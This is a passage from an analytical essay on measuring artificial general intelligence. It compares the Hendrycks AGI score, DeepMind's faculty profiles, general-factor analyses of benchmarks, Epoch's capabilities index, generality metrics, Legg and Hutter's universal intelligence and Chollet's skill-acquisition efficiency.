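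Many of the tasks are also pass or fail. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the SimpleQA questions, so it got none of the 4%. A model that made up answers to 6% of them would also have got none. A system that scores zero may therefore have narrowly missed a pass mark rather than lack the ability altogether.

### GPT-4 and GPT-5

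| Ability (10% each) | Examples of tasks | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense, popular culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a manual, writing an essay, finding typos | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Logic puzzles, finding hidden rules, planning a trip | 0% | 7% |
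| Working memory | Reversing a list, comparing sounds, following a long film | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story or a phone number days later | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, not making up facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Describing images, rotating shapes, drawing diagrams | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, talking naturally, judging rhythm | 0% | 6% |
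| Speed | Reading, reacting to a signal, moving a mouse pointer | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

A third of the 30-point rise came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Most of the rest came from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing.

GPT-5 has a jagged profile, with some abilities far above the human level and others far below it. It got full marks for mathematics, including undergraduate probability, but no credit for remembering a conversation from the day before.

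Its poor vision also lowered its scores for other abilities. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when they received descriptions instead of pictures, which was enough to beat most people. An engineer found that merely enlarging some visual puzzles made models much worse at solving them. Both results suggest that the models saw poorly but reasoned fairly well about what they could see.

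Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to fix nearly every remaining weakness except long-term memory storage, which they thought would need a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Perfect memory alone would have raised GPT-5's score only to 67%.

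The definition's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, so Hendrycks and colleagues seem not to have scored any newer model. In September, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that nobody had directly tested GPT-6 Astra on some of the abilities proposed as parts of general intelligence. The 57% score belongs to GPT-5, a model from August 2025, so it is a poor guide to what AI can do now.

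### Capability contortions

Developers often use a model's strengths to cover for its weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they make AI look more general than it is.

The paper's main example is memory. GPT-5 can't learn permanently from its conversations, but it can take a lot of text into its context window, the material a model can work with at one time. A programmer can load an entire codebase into the window each morning, and the model will seem to know the project. This is expensive, and a very long context can make it harder for the model to pick out what matters. After weeks of work, there is too much to load.

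Search is another workaround. A model that makes up facts can avoid many errors by looking things up before it answers. But it is still unreliable when it answers from what it learned in training, and a search engine has no record of what its user decided last month.

To exclude both workarounds, the rules of the AGI score have testers start a new session before testing long-term memory and switch off internet search. Burnell and colleagues, who would test the whole system, prefer to decide test by test which tools to allow, since a test of memory for historical events no longer measures memory if the system can search the web.

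The two approaches could give opposite results for an assistant that saves notes on its users and reads them before each conversation. If the notes count as part of the system, it may have a decent long-term memory, and if they count as an external tool, it has none. Nobody concludes that people who rely on diaries have no memory. A fairer test would be whether the notes still work after months of use, at a cost someone would pay. Many workarounds that look impressive at first would probably fail that test.

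### What a phone and an adult would score

A threshold of 100% on the AGI score excludes all the ordinary tools. The chess engine would score 0%. The spreadsheet might score 2%, for doing basic arithmetic and doing it fast, if someone typed in the sums. The search engine would score very little, because it returns pages rather than answers.

The smartphone would do better than either. Its apps can transcribe speech about as accurately as people do (4%), read a sentence aloud in a natural voice (2%) and do arithmetic instantly (2%). It can also store a phone number for two days and reproduce it exactly (1%), if testers count a notes app as part of the phone. With the notes app counted, the phone would score about 9% in total and beat GPT-5 at long-term memory storage, which shows how little a single ability can reveal about generality.

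The well-educated adult standard is a bigger problem, because almost no one would score 100%. Only about one person in ten would earn all the points for Raven's matrices. The speed tests use the average adult as the benchmark, so a typical adult would fail roughly half of them. Full marks also require multivariable calculus, competition-level algebra, top grades in two sciences and being able to make a short video of something like a bear catching a fish.

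Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a college degree. But their definition refers to a well-educated adult, and a threshold that such adults can meet would have to be lower. The obvious choice is their typical total, which the paper doesn't report.

### DeepMind's profiles without a total

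In a framework published in March 2026, Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same private tasks to an AI system and a large sample of adults, then calculating the share of adults the system beats on each of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. Problem solving and social cognition combine several of the others.

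The tasks should include some that are easy for people but hard for AI, and some that test the limits of human ability. Testers should also report how uncertain each result is, because the wording of a question can change a system's score, and the same system can give very different answers when it repeats a task.

This list differs from the ten abilities in the AGI score. Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics make up 30% of the AGI score, but none of them is a separate faculty in DeepMind's framework, where factual knowledge is part of memory. Social cognition is one of DeepMind's ten faculties, but the direct test of understanding other minds counts for only 2% of the AGI score, and other social skills are spread among several abilities.

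DeepMind's list also leaves out speed. Burnell and colleagues would still measure how fast a system responds, but point out that this depends partly on hardware and network connections. That seems right, since GPT-5 lost 7% for slowness, and a company could recover some of that by buying faster chips without making the model more intelligent.

They don't add the faculties up. A system that falls below the human median on even one of them is likely to struggle in some real situations, they argue, and a total could conceal that. (They also want separate tests of how willing a system is to take risks and how it treats people, since a capable system may still behave badly.)

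The framework has a much better human comparison than the AGI score, but so far it is only a plan. The paper illustrates it with three imaginary systems and, unlike the AGI score, gives no results for real ones. According to Burnell and colleagues, good benchmarks exist for problem solving, perception and knowledge, but many of them are public, and there are large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They are working with academic researchers on private tests to fill the gaps.

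### How far strengths can make up for weaknesses

Turning a profile into a threshold requires deciding how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, which researchers call compensability. The AGI score is a simple average, so ten extra points in mathematics offset ten lost points in memory. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, so they recommend publishing the whole profile.

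Henry Molaison came close to being a human example. After brain surgery in 1953, he could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events. He later scored 112 on an IQ test, which is above average, and he could hold a conversation, but he needed care for the rest of his life because these abilities couldn't make up for the one he had lost.

Compensability doesn't matter at a threshold of 100%, because a system can average 100% only by getting full marks for everything. But if the threshold is lower, as it must be for adults to pass, a high score in one area can offset a low score in another, so which systems qualify can depend on how the scores are combined.

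Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, compares different methods by using power means, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent. For *n* abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ, each from 0 to 100, the power mean with exponent *p* is:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

This doesn't work when *p* is 0, because it would mean dividing by zero. In that case, the mean is the *n*th root of all the scores multiplied together:

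M₀ = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

Lower exponents give more weight to the weakest scores, and at minus infinity only the lowest score matters. A single score of 0 would reduce any mean with an exponent of 0 or below to 0, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of 0.000001.

The table applies four exponents to a simple pair of scores, to an imaginary lookup tool and to GPT-5. The lookup tool scores 90 for knowledge, 60 for mathematics, 30 for speed and 0 for everything else.

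| Exponent | Type of mean | Scores of 80 and 20 | Lookup tool, floor of 0.000001 | GPT-5, floor of 0.000001 | GPT-5, floor of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic (the usual average) | 50 | 18 | 57 | 57 |
| 0 | Geometric | 40 | Almost 0 | 10 | 39 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 32 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 9 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 20 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 1 |

The lookup tool can only find facts and calculate, yet its average of 18 is two thirds of GPT-4's 27. Its lowest score is 0, and the stricter means all put it near 0, which is appropriate for an ordinary tool. But they also put GPT-4 near 0, because it scored 0 on four of the ten abilities. These means would exclude both systems, and would not show that GPT-4 could do far more.

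To avoid choosing one exponent, Fourati averages the results for all exponents from −1 to 1. GPT-5 then falls from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. (The 58% is a point higher than the total in the current version of the AGI definition.)

The fall to 24% depends heavily on the choice of floor. GPT-5 has only one zero, for long-term memory storage. Its geometric mean is about 10 with a floor of 0.000001 and about 39 with a floor of 1, and no measurement can show which floor is right for its memory score. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16, which fits a floor of 0.0001, as if the calculation had used scores from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100. With a floor of 1, GPT-5's combined score would be about 36%.

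The same zero makes the stricter means extremely sensitive to small improvements. Fourati imagines a "GPT-6" that matches GPT-5 except for a score of 30 on long-term memory storage. The usual average would rise only from 57 to 60, but the geometric mean would jump from 10 to 54. A zero may only mean that a model missed a pass mark, so it makes little sense for the overall score to depend on it so heavily.

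The choice of exponent matters much less when none of the scores is zero. Fourati also applied the method to 17 ordinary benchmarks, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged about 72% and had a combined score of 67%.

Fourati argues that 24% is the more realistic figure for GPT-5 because it is closer to the 10% and 18% that two versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. This isn't much support, because an easier set of puzzles would have matched the 58%.

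A simpler rule would require a certain average and a modest minimum for each ability, such as the 5th percentile of adults. The lookup tool and a system with no long-term memory would both fail. But if the abilities were unrelated, about 60% of adults would clear all ten minimums (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). The actual share is probably higher, because the abilities are related. This rule would need the human measurements that DeepMind has proposed, but it wouldn't need a floor.

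### Whether human tests suit machines

A person who does well at a test of working memory probably has a good working memory, because psychologists have spent decades checking what the test measures in people. They haven't done the same for machines. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* makes this objection carefully. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) accepts a score as a description of how a system did on certain tasks, but requires separate evidence before anyone uses it to predict other behavior or to compare different kinds of system. It cites a study in which models' scores on human psychological tests didn't predict how they ranked on matching practical tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings even ran in opposite directions. (Those are attitudes, though, and tests of ability may hold up better.)

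*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, versions of three tests designed for people. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can't contain one. People's main difficulty was remembering which boxes they had opened, and with a full record of their moves they scored 98%. The models always had the full record, but several still scored near zero on the hard version with images. When the researchers added a text description to the images, GPT-5 improved from 63% to 99%.

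A low score on this test therefore means poor memory in a person but mostly trouble with images in GPT-5. Similarly, on Raven's matrices, models did better with text and people did better with pictures. The human groups had only 9 to 11 people, but the differences were large. The models did best on a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning, and several reached the human range. GPT-5 had received no points for a test of the same kind in the AGI score, so results can also depend heavily on the version of the test.

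These results are a good reason not to treat a score for "working memory" as a measurement of something inside the machine. They do less to undermine a threshold based on performance, because a system that can't keep track of which boxes it has opened will be bad at some useful work, whatever the cause. Burnell and colleagues also assess a system only by what it can do, as in DeepMind's levels, and the variety of formats they ask for would help to separate poor visual perception from poor memory.

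*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes much further, arguing that one mind can't fully evaluate another that works on fundamentally different principles, so people may never be able to judge machine intelligence properly. It may be true that a full evaluation is impossible, but a threshold requires much less. For example, people can test whether a dog finds hidden drugs even though they can't smell what it smells.

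The weights are easier to criticize. Planning is worth 1% of the AGI score, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, while transcribing speech is worth 4%. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten broad abilities equally because they don't know which matter most in machines. In people, on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts performance on other tests, but they didn't want to assume the same of AI. They admit that other weights could be reasonable.

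Different weights would change the total considerably. If long-term memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 44%. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted double, it would score about 66%. No choice of weights could get GPT-5 to 100%, but the weights would determine whether it reached a threshold of 60%.

Basing the list on an older theory gives it some protection, because it meets Aguilera Briones's demand for a range of tasks fixed in advance. But he separates the theory's independent origins from the later decisions about which tests to use, how to weight them and who certifies the results. The psychologists who developed CHC theory had no stake in the AGI debate, but some of the people who might make those decisions do. He also notes that the definition doesn't specify whether a system that only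 responds to prompts can qualify.

A machine might also be general without having every human ability. Someone blind from birth would lose the 10% for visual processing and much of the score for working memory, but blindness doesn't make a person less generally intelligent. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, and that some human faculties may not matter in machines. AI can also have abilities that people lack, such as sensing distances with lasers, and Burnell and colleagues expect to revise their list as more of these appear.

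Burnell and colleagues still hold that a system that lags behind people in any of the ten faculties doesn't match the generality of human intelligence. That is reasonable if AGI means an AI that can do everything a human mind can do, but less convincing if it means an AI that can handle a very wide range of tasks. A system could have terrible eyesight and slow reactions and still run a business, write software and learn a new trade from a manual. They say that researchers still need to find out how much a weakness in each faculty affects real work. Until that is known, nobody can be sure which of the ten a general system needs.

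## The general factor in benchmark results

The AGI score adds up ten abilities with weights that people chose. Factor analysis can instead calculate weights from how scores rise and fall together. Researchers who apply it to AI benchmarks usually find a strong general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. Ordinary software could produce the same pattern, so a general factor doesn't by itself show that the models are becoming generally intelligent.

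### From mental tests to benchmarks

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others. He suggested that a single general intelligence, which he called *g*, contributed to performance on all of them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) states that one dimension typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores.

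To look for the same thing in AI, a researcher makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and then works through these steps:

1. **Standardize the scores.** Subtract each column's average and divide by its standard deviation, so that every entry shows how far a model is above or below the other models.
2. **Calculate the correlations.** A correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks separate the models in exactly the same way, and 0 means that a score on one gives no hint about the other.
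3. **Find the first component.** This is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The second component is the next such sum that has no correlation with the first, and so on.
4. **Compare with chance.** Run the same steps on random numbers in a table of the same size, and keep only the components that beat the random ones.

If every pair of *K* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, the first component accounts for (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K* of the variance. Ten human tests with correlations of 0.4 would give 46%. Twelve benchmarks with correlations of 0.79, the average that Zhu found, would give 81%. (Factor analysis in the strict sense also sets aside the variation peculiar to each test, so its percentages aren't quite comparable with these.)

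Even in people, a general factor needn't be a single thing in the brain. Krakauer describes two ways test scores could rise together without a common cause. Each test may draw on many small abilities, so that any two tests share some of them. Or abilities may help each other develop, as when a child who reads well learns more words and then finds other subjects easier.

### How much one factor accounts for

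Haznitrama and colleagues analyzed scores from a public leaderboard and found a single factor on which all ten benchmarks had high weights. Zhu used a later version of the same leaderboard, with 421 configurations, each being one model at one setting for how much it reasons. Only 96 of them had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a more varied set of benchmarks, including video and computer games, and fills in missing scores with estimates based on similar models.

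| Study | Sample | Method | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | Principal components | 79.4% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Principal components | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores, benchmarks from 2023 onward | Principal components | About half |

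The number of factors is less certain. In a 2023 study of 29 models, Ryan Burnell and others found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicting results partly to sets of tests that may not cover everything relevant. Zhu adds that the number depends on the rule for deciding which factors to keep.

Much of the general factor comes from newer and larger models doing better at nearly everything. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounts for about half the variation in models' factor scores. When he removed the date trend from every benchmark, the factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty was large enough that the true fall might be zero. Krakauer's figure fell from 90% to 77% after a similar adjustment. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*,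 Kearns (2025) found that the dominant factor on an older leaderboard seemed to be mostly a proxy for model size.

Krakauer also argues that the factor has passed its peak. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward. He thinks it weakened because developers began to specialize in reasoning. This could be true, but four models are far too few to show it, as he acknowledges. When he added the models one by one in order of release, the share never fell below 90%. The older benchmarks were also close to saturated when the last four models were released, so the remaining differences may have been mostly noise.

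His evidence for hidden specialization has a similar weakness. After he removed the first component from five benchmarks, most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. But the five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in that component, so removing it would bring the average to about −0.25 whichever models were tested. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programming tasks (0.53).

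### Epoch's capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the general factor to compare models that have taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, place models and benchmarks on one scale with this equation:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 2, the equation gives 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5.

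Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, adjusting all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predictions as close as possible to the real scores. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks, much as chess players who have never played each other can be compared by their ratings.

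Ho and colleagues assume that one number can describe a model's capabilities. They write that this is "of course not the case", but that the assumption works surprisingly well. Among benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation accounts for 81% of the variation on average. The capability estimates also predict METR's time horizons better than most individual benchmarks do.

The index can't provide a threshold for AGI by itself, because its zero and its units are arbitrary. Adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore had to fix one easy benchmark at zero. The public version sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI warns that a model's value is meaningful only when compared with another model's.

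People could take the benchmarks and get a rating, but one number would probably describe them badly. The equation assumes that everyone finds the same benchmarks hard. Haznitrama and colleagues compared which versions of their tests were hardest for people and for models. For eight of the ten models, the order of difficulty had no clear relation to the human order or was partly reversed. An adult who found picture puzzles easy and graduate chemistry impossible, for example, would get a middling rating that predicted neither result.

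### What the general factor misses

Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's article, also looked at the second component, which he called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI. Models that scored high on the component were good at using computers and acting as agents, but relatively bad at video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics.

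The earlier result was only borderline distinguishable from noise, but later results point the same way. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each model's results in a field with its general index. Claude models have kept their advantage in software, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 have nearly closed the gap in mathematics. A developer can apparently change a model's relative strengths by choosing what to work on.

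Many definitions of AGI refer to valuable work, so it matters more for AGI whether economic benchmarks measure something beyond the general factor. This is a question of construct validity, or how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Researchers often neglect it. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks, only 53% of which came with any evidence of construct validity.

He examined four economic benchmarks: GDPval, two tests of agents that deal with customers (one of them in banking), and a test of command-line work. He first tested whether the four had enough variation in common, apart from the general factor, to form a factor of their own. They didn't, because a second component accounted for only as much variation as 0.91 benchmarks, and it would have needed 1.57 to stand out from random numbers.

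In his second test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, first using their simple average and then using three separate factors. For the economic benchmarks, the average accounted for 77% of the variation and the three factors for 81%. The improvement is small but unlikely to be due to chance, which suggests that a single index leaves out some information.

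The two tests give different results mainly because their standards differ. In one, a new factor has to stand out from noise, which is hard with only 96 configurations. In the other, it has to improve predictions only slightly. Zhu found that improvement with linear methods, which fitted best, but the single average predicted better with methods based on decision trees.

The three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more on average. So there is little sign that the single index misses a special ability to do paid work. When predicting each economic benchmark, Zhu kept the other three among the predictors. Hiding all four at once would better test whether they measure anything that academic benchmarks don't. Until someone does that, the safest conclusion is that they mostly measure the same general factor.

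One of Haznitrama and colleagues' own tests, Raven's matrices in picture form, did measure something different from standard benchmarks. Models' scores on it had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on those benchmarks. The sample was only ten models, but the result suggests that the general factor depends partly on which benchmarks are popular.

### The office suite

Imagine that a magazine reviews five successive versions of an office suite and gives each function a score out of 100:

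| Version | Documents | Calculation | Slides | Email | Settling a customer's complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 25 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 45 | 40 | 30 | 35 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 45 | 55 | 0 |
| 4 | 75 | 70 | 65 | 70 | 0 |
| 5 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 85 | 0 |

The correlations among the first four functions are all above 0.99, and the first component accounts for more than 99% of their variance. That is a stronger general factor than in any of the AI studies above, but version 5 isn't generally intelligent. The functions improved together because the company paid programmers to work on all of them.

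The complaints column has no effect on the result because every version scores 0. With no variation to analyze, a statistician would have to leave the column out. A general factor therefore can't show that an ability is missing if every system lacks it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got zero for long-term memory storage in the AGI score, and if all other models did too, that ability would also have to be left out of the analysis.

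Standardizing the scores also removes any information about how good the systems are. If the magazine took 20 points off every calculation score, the factor would be the same. The gap between scores on real benchmarks can be much larger. GPT-5.2 matched professionals on GDPval but failed nearly every project in the Remote Labor Index. If other models rank in much the same order on both, the two benchmarks will still share a strong factor.

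A general factor in benchmark results shows that systems rank similarly across tests. It doesn't show that any of them is general, and it can't show where human level is because the results include no human scores.

Much of the AI factor remains after researchers remove the date trend, but the same could be true of a general factor among rival suites. If a rich company's suite beat a poor company's at every function each year, a general factor would remain among suites released at the same time, so it would not come entirely from the passage of time.

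A better objection is that a language model is one network, not a bundle of separate programs. Training it to predict text improved translation, summarizing and many other tasks at once, whereas separate programs have to be improved one by one. Burnham describes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs all the tasks, so improving it improves everything. In his "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all that work because customers want all the abilities. He points out that benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, and takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent one.

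OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* is closer to the deep view. It argues that a remarkable range of abilities has followed from progress on one measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further for particular uses. (Lower is better.)

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by comparing loss with scores on the company's own version of Epoch's index. The figures below come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article:

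| Model | Pretraining loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss but are 22 points apart on the index. That gap is larger than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch's public scale. Pretraining loss is therefore not the single quantity behind the general factor. This doesn't rule out a deep world, because the later training that improved o1 and o3 might have strengthened a broad reasoning ability.

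To find out, researchers would have to change one ability and see what happens to the rest, for example by training a model only on programming and testing its legal writing. Burnham suggests testing models on unusual tasks, but outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual.

### Measuring the generality of one system

Spearman's factor describes a group, so it can't show whether one member is more general than another. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure of generality for a single system. By this measure, a system is fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, even if it fails at everything harder.

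Let ψ(*h*) be the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that the system does successfully. Four formulas then give its capability Ψ, spread S and generality Γ:

- Ψ = ∫ψ(*h*) d*h*, the area under the curve of success against difficulty
- M = ∫*h*ψ(*h*) d*h*, which is larger when the successes are on harder tasks
- S = √(2M − Ψ²)
- Γ = 1/S

Three imaginary systems have the same capability on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10:

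| System | What it can do | Capability | Spread | Generality | Rescaled generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything up to 5, nothing harder | 5 | 0 | Infinite | 1 |
| B | Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | Nothing up to 5, everything harder | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 | −1 |

All three would have the same average on a test with equal numbers of tasks at each difficulty. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) makes this its main argument against judging models by averages, since an average doesn't show whether a model fails trivial tasks or only the hardest ones. But the paper uses a different formula for spread, which is worse than the original and would rate A and C equally general.

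Rescaling matters for narrow tools. Suppose chess makes up 1% of the tasks at every difficulty, and a chess engine does all of those and nothing else. Its spread is only about 1, mostly because it completes so few tasks, so its unscaled generality is about 1, five times system B's. The rescaled score is 0 for both systems. But if all the tasks were chess problems, the engine could look extremely general, so this measure also needs a broad list of tasks.

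Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had 48 people and 12 programs continue series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns were highly capable but less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series but failed easy ones that followed another kind of rule. In a separate test, 496 people solved mazes of varying difficulty. No single factor accounted for more than 12.3% of the variance, yet some individuals were very general. Conversely, a group with a strong general factor may include a few extreme specialists.

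METR's time-horizon curves use a similar idea but measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. GPT-5 reliably passed some tasks near its horizon and reliably failed others. This kind of unevenness lowers generality, but it could also mean that human time is a poor measure of how difficult a task is for AI.

A threshold for AGI would need a minimum capability as well as a minimum generality, because an assistant that could do every trivial task but nothing harder would get a perfect score for generality. People could take the same tests to show where to set the minimum capability. But the results would depend on a common scale of difficulty for tasks as different as settling a complaint and proving a theorem, and researchers haven't agreed on one.

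## Learning unfamiliar tasks

Most of the measures so far score what a system can already do. Some researchers think that intelligence is the ability to acquire skills, and that the skills are only its product. If they are right, a fair test must use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have prepared for.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a phrase that sums up about 70 earlier definitions. (This is the same Shane Legg who later co-founded DeepMind.) They then turn the phrase into a formula:

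Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- **π** is the agent, which chooses an action after each thing it observes.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. It answers each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number.
- **E** contains every environment that a computer could simulate, as long as the total reward can't exceed 1.
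- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in the environment.
- **K(μ)** is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight. It halves with every extra bit, so a 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one.

Agents that learn quickly tend to score well on Legg and Hutter's measure because they start earning rewards sooner. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very badly because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue would earn little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that just keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards. They point out that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its programmers rewrote it.

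Nobody can calculate the score exactly. To be sure of K(μ), someone would have to check that no shorter program describes the environment, but some of those programs run forever, and no general method can tell which ones. Researchers instead estimate the score by testing an agent in a sample of environments, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) sets out to do.

The score also depends on the programming language, or "reference machine", used to write the programs. Switching languages changes every K(μ) by at most a fixed number of bits, but that can still change scores a lot. In a language where the one-bit program "0" means chess and every other program starts with "1", chess would have a weight of one half, and everything else together would have at most one half. A chess engine that always won would then score at least 0.5, which is the maximum for an agent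 that could do everything except play chess.

This example is extreme, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the problem is general. With a suitable choice of machine, any strategy that a computer can follow scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score under the original definition, can score close to the minimum. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective". In 2007 he and Legg had expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. They may be right, but people would still have to agree on a machine.

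*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out another problem, which is that environments of 100 bits or less determine almost the entire score. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters, and describing a day in an office would take far more. Legg and Hutter weren't sure that a person would outscore some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialized for human senses. Universal intelligence excludes the chess engine, at least on ordinary reference machines, but no one can use it to set a threshold that an adult would pass.

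### How developers buy skill

Under the formula for universal intelligence, an agent whose designer gave it the right moves earns the same reward as one that worked them out. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, considers this difference essential in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that developers can reach any level of skill they like at a known task by programming it in or supplying enough training data.

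An engineer can study one type of IQ question and write a program that answers it. The program will get an excellent score, but all the intelligence involved was the engineer's. Stored data can also produce high scores without any intelligence in the program. For example, a program could store an enormous number of situations from a video game, each with the right action, and respond to anything new by looking up the closest match. With enough data, this lookup table could play the game superbly.

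Chollet gives the real example of OpenAI Five, a system that beat top human players at the team battle game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. It could play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

This helps explain why a high score can mean less for a machine than for a person. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays well must have learned to, and could presumably have learned other things.

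### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. For a single task, his formula comes down to:

score = skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

**Priors** are the share of the solution that the system had before it started learning. **Experience** is the relevant new information it receives while learning, measured on the same scale. It can exceed 1, because a slow learner may need the same information several times. **Generalization difficulty** is the share of the solution that can't be found either in the original system or in the simplest program that handles the practice examples. It is zero if the final test requires nothing new. (The full formula also weights each task by how much people value it, then averages over many tasks and possible courses of training.)

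Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar card game, and each ends up winning 80% of its games against the same opponent. One needs a few dozen practice games and the other needs many thousands. A third program also wins 80% of the time because its author wrote a good strategy into it. With invented figures, they might score as follows:

| System | Skill | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
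|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Slow learner | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Program with a built-in strategy | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

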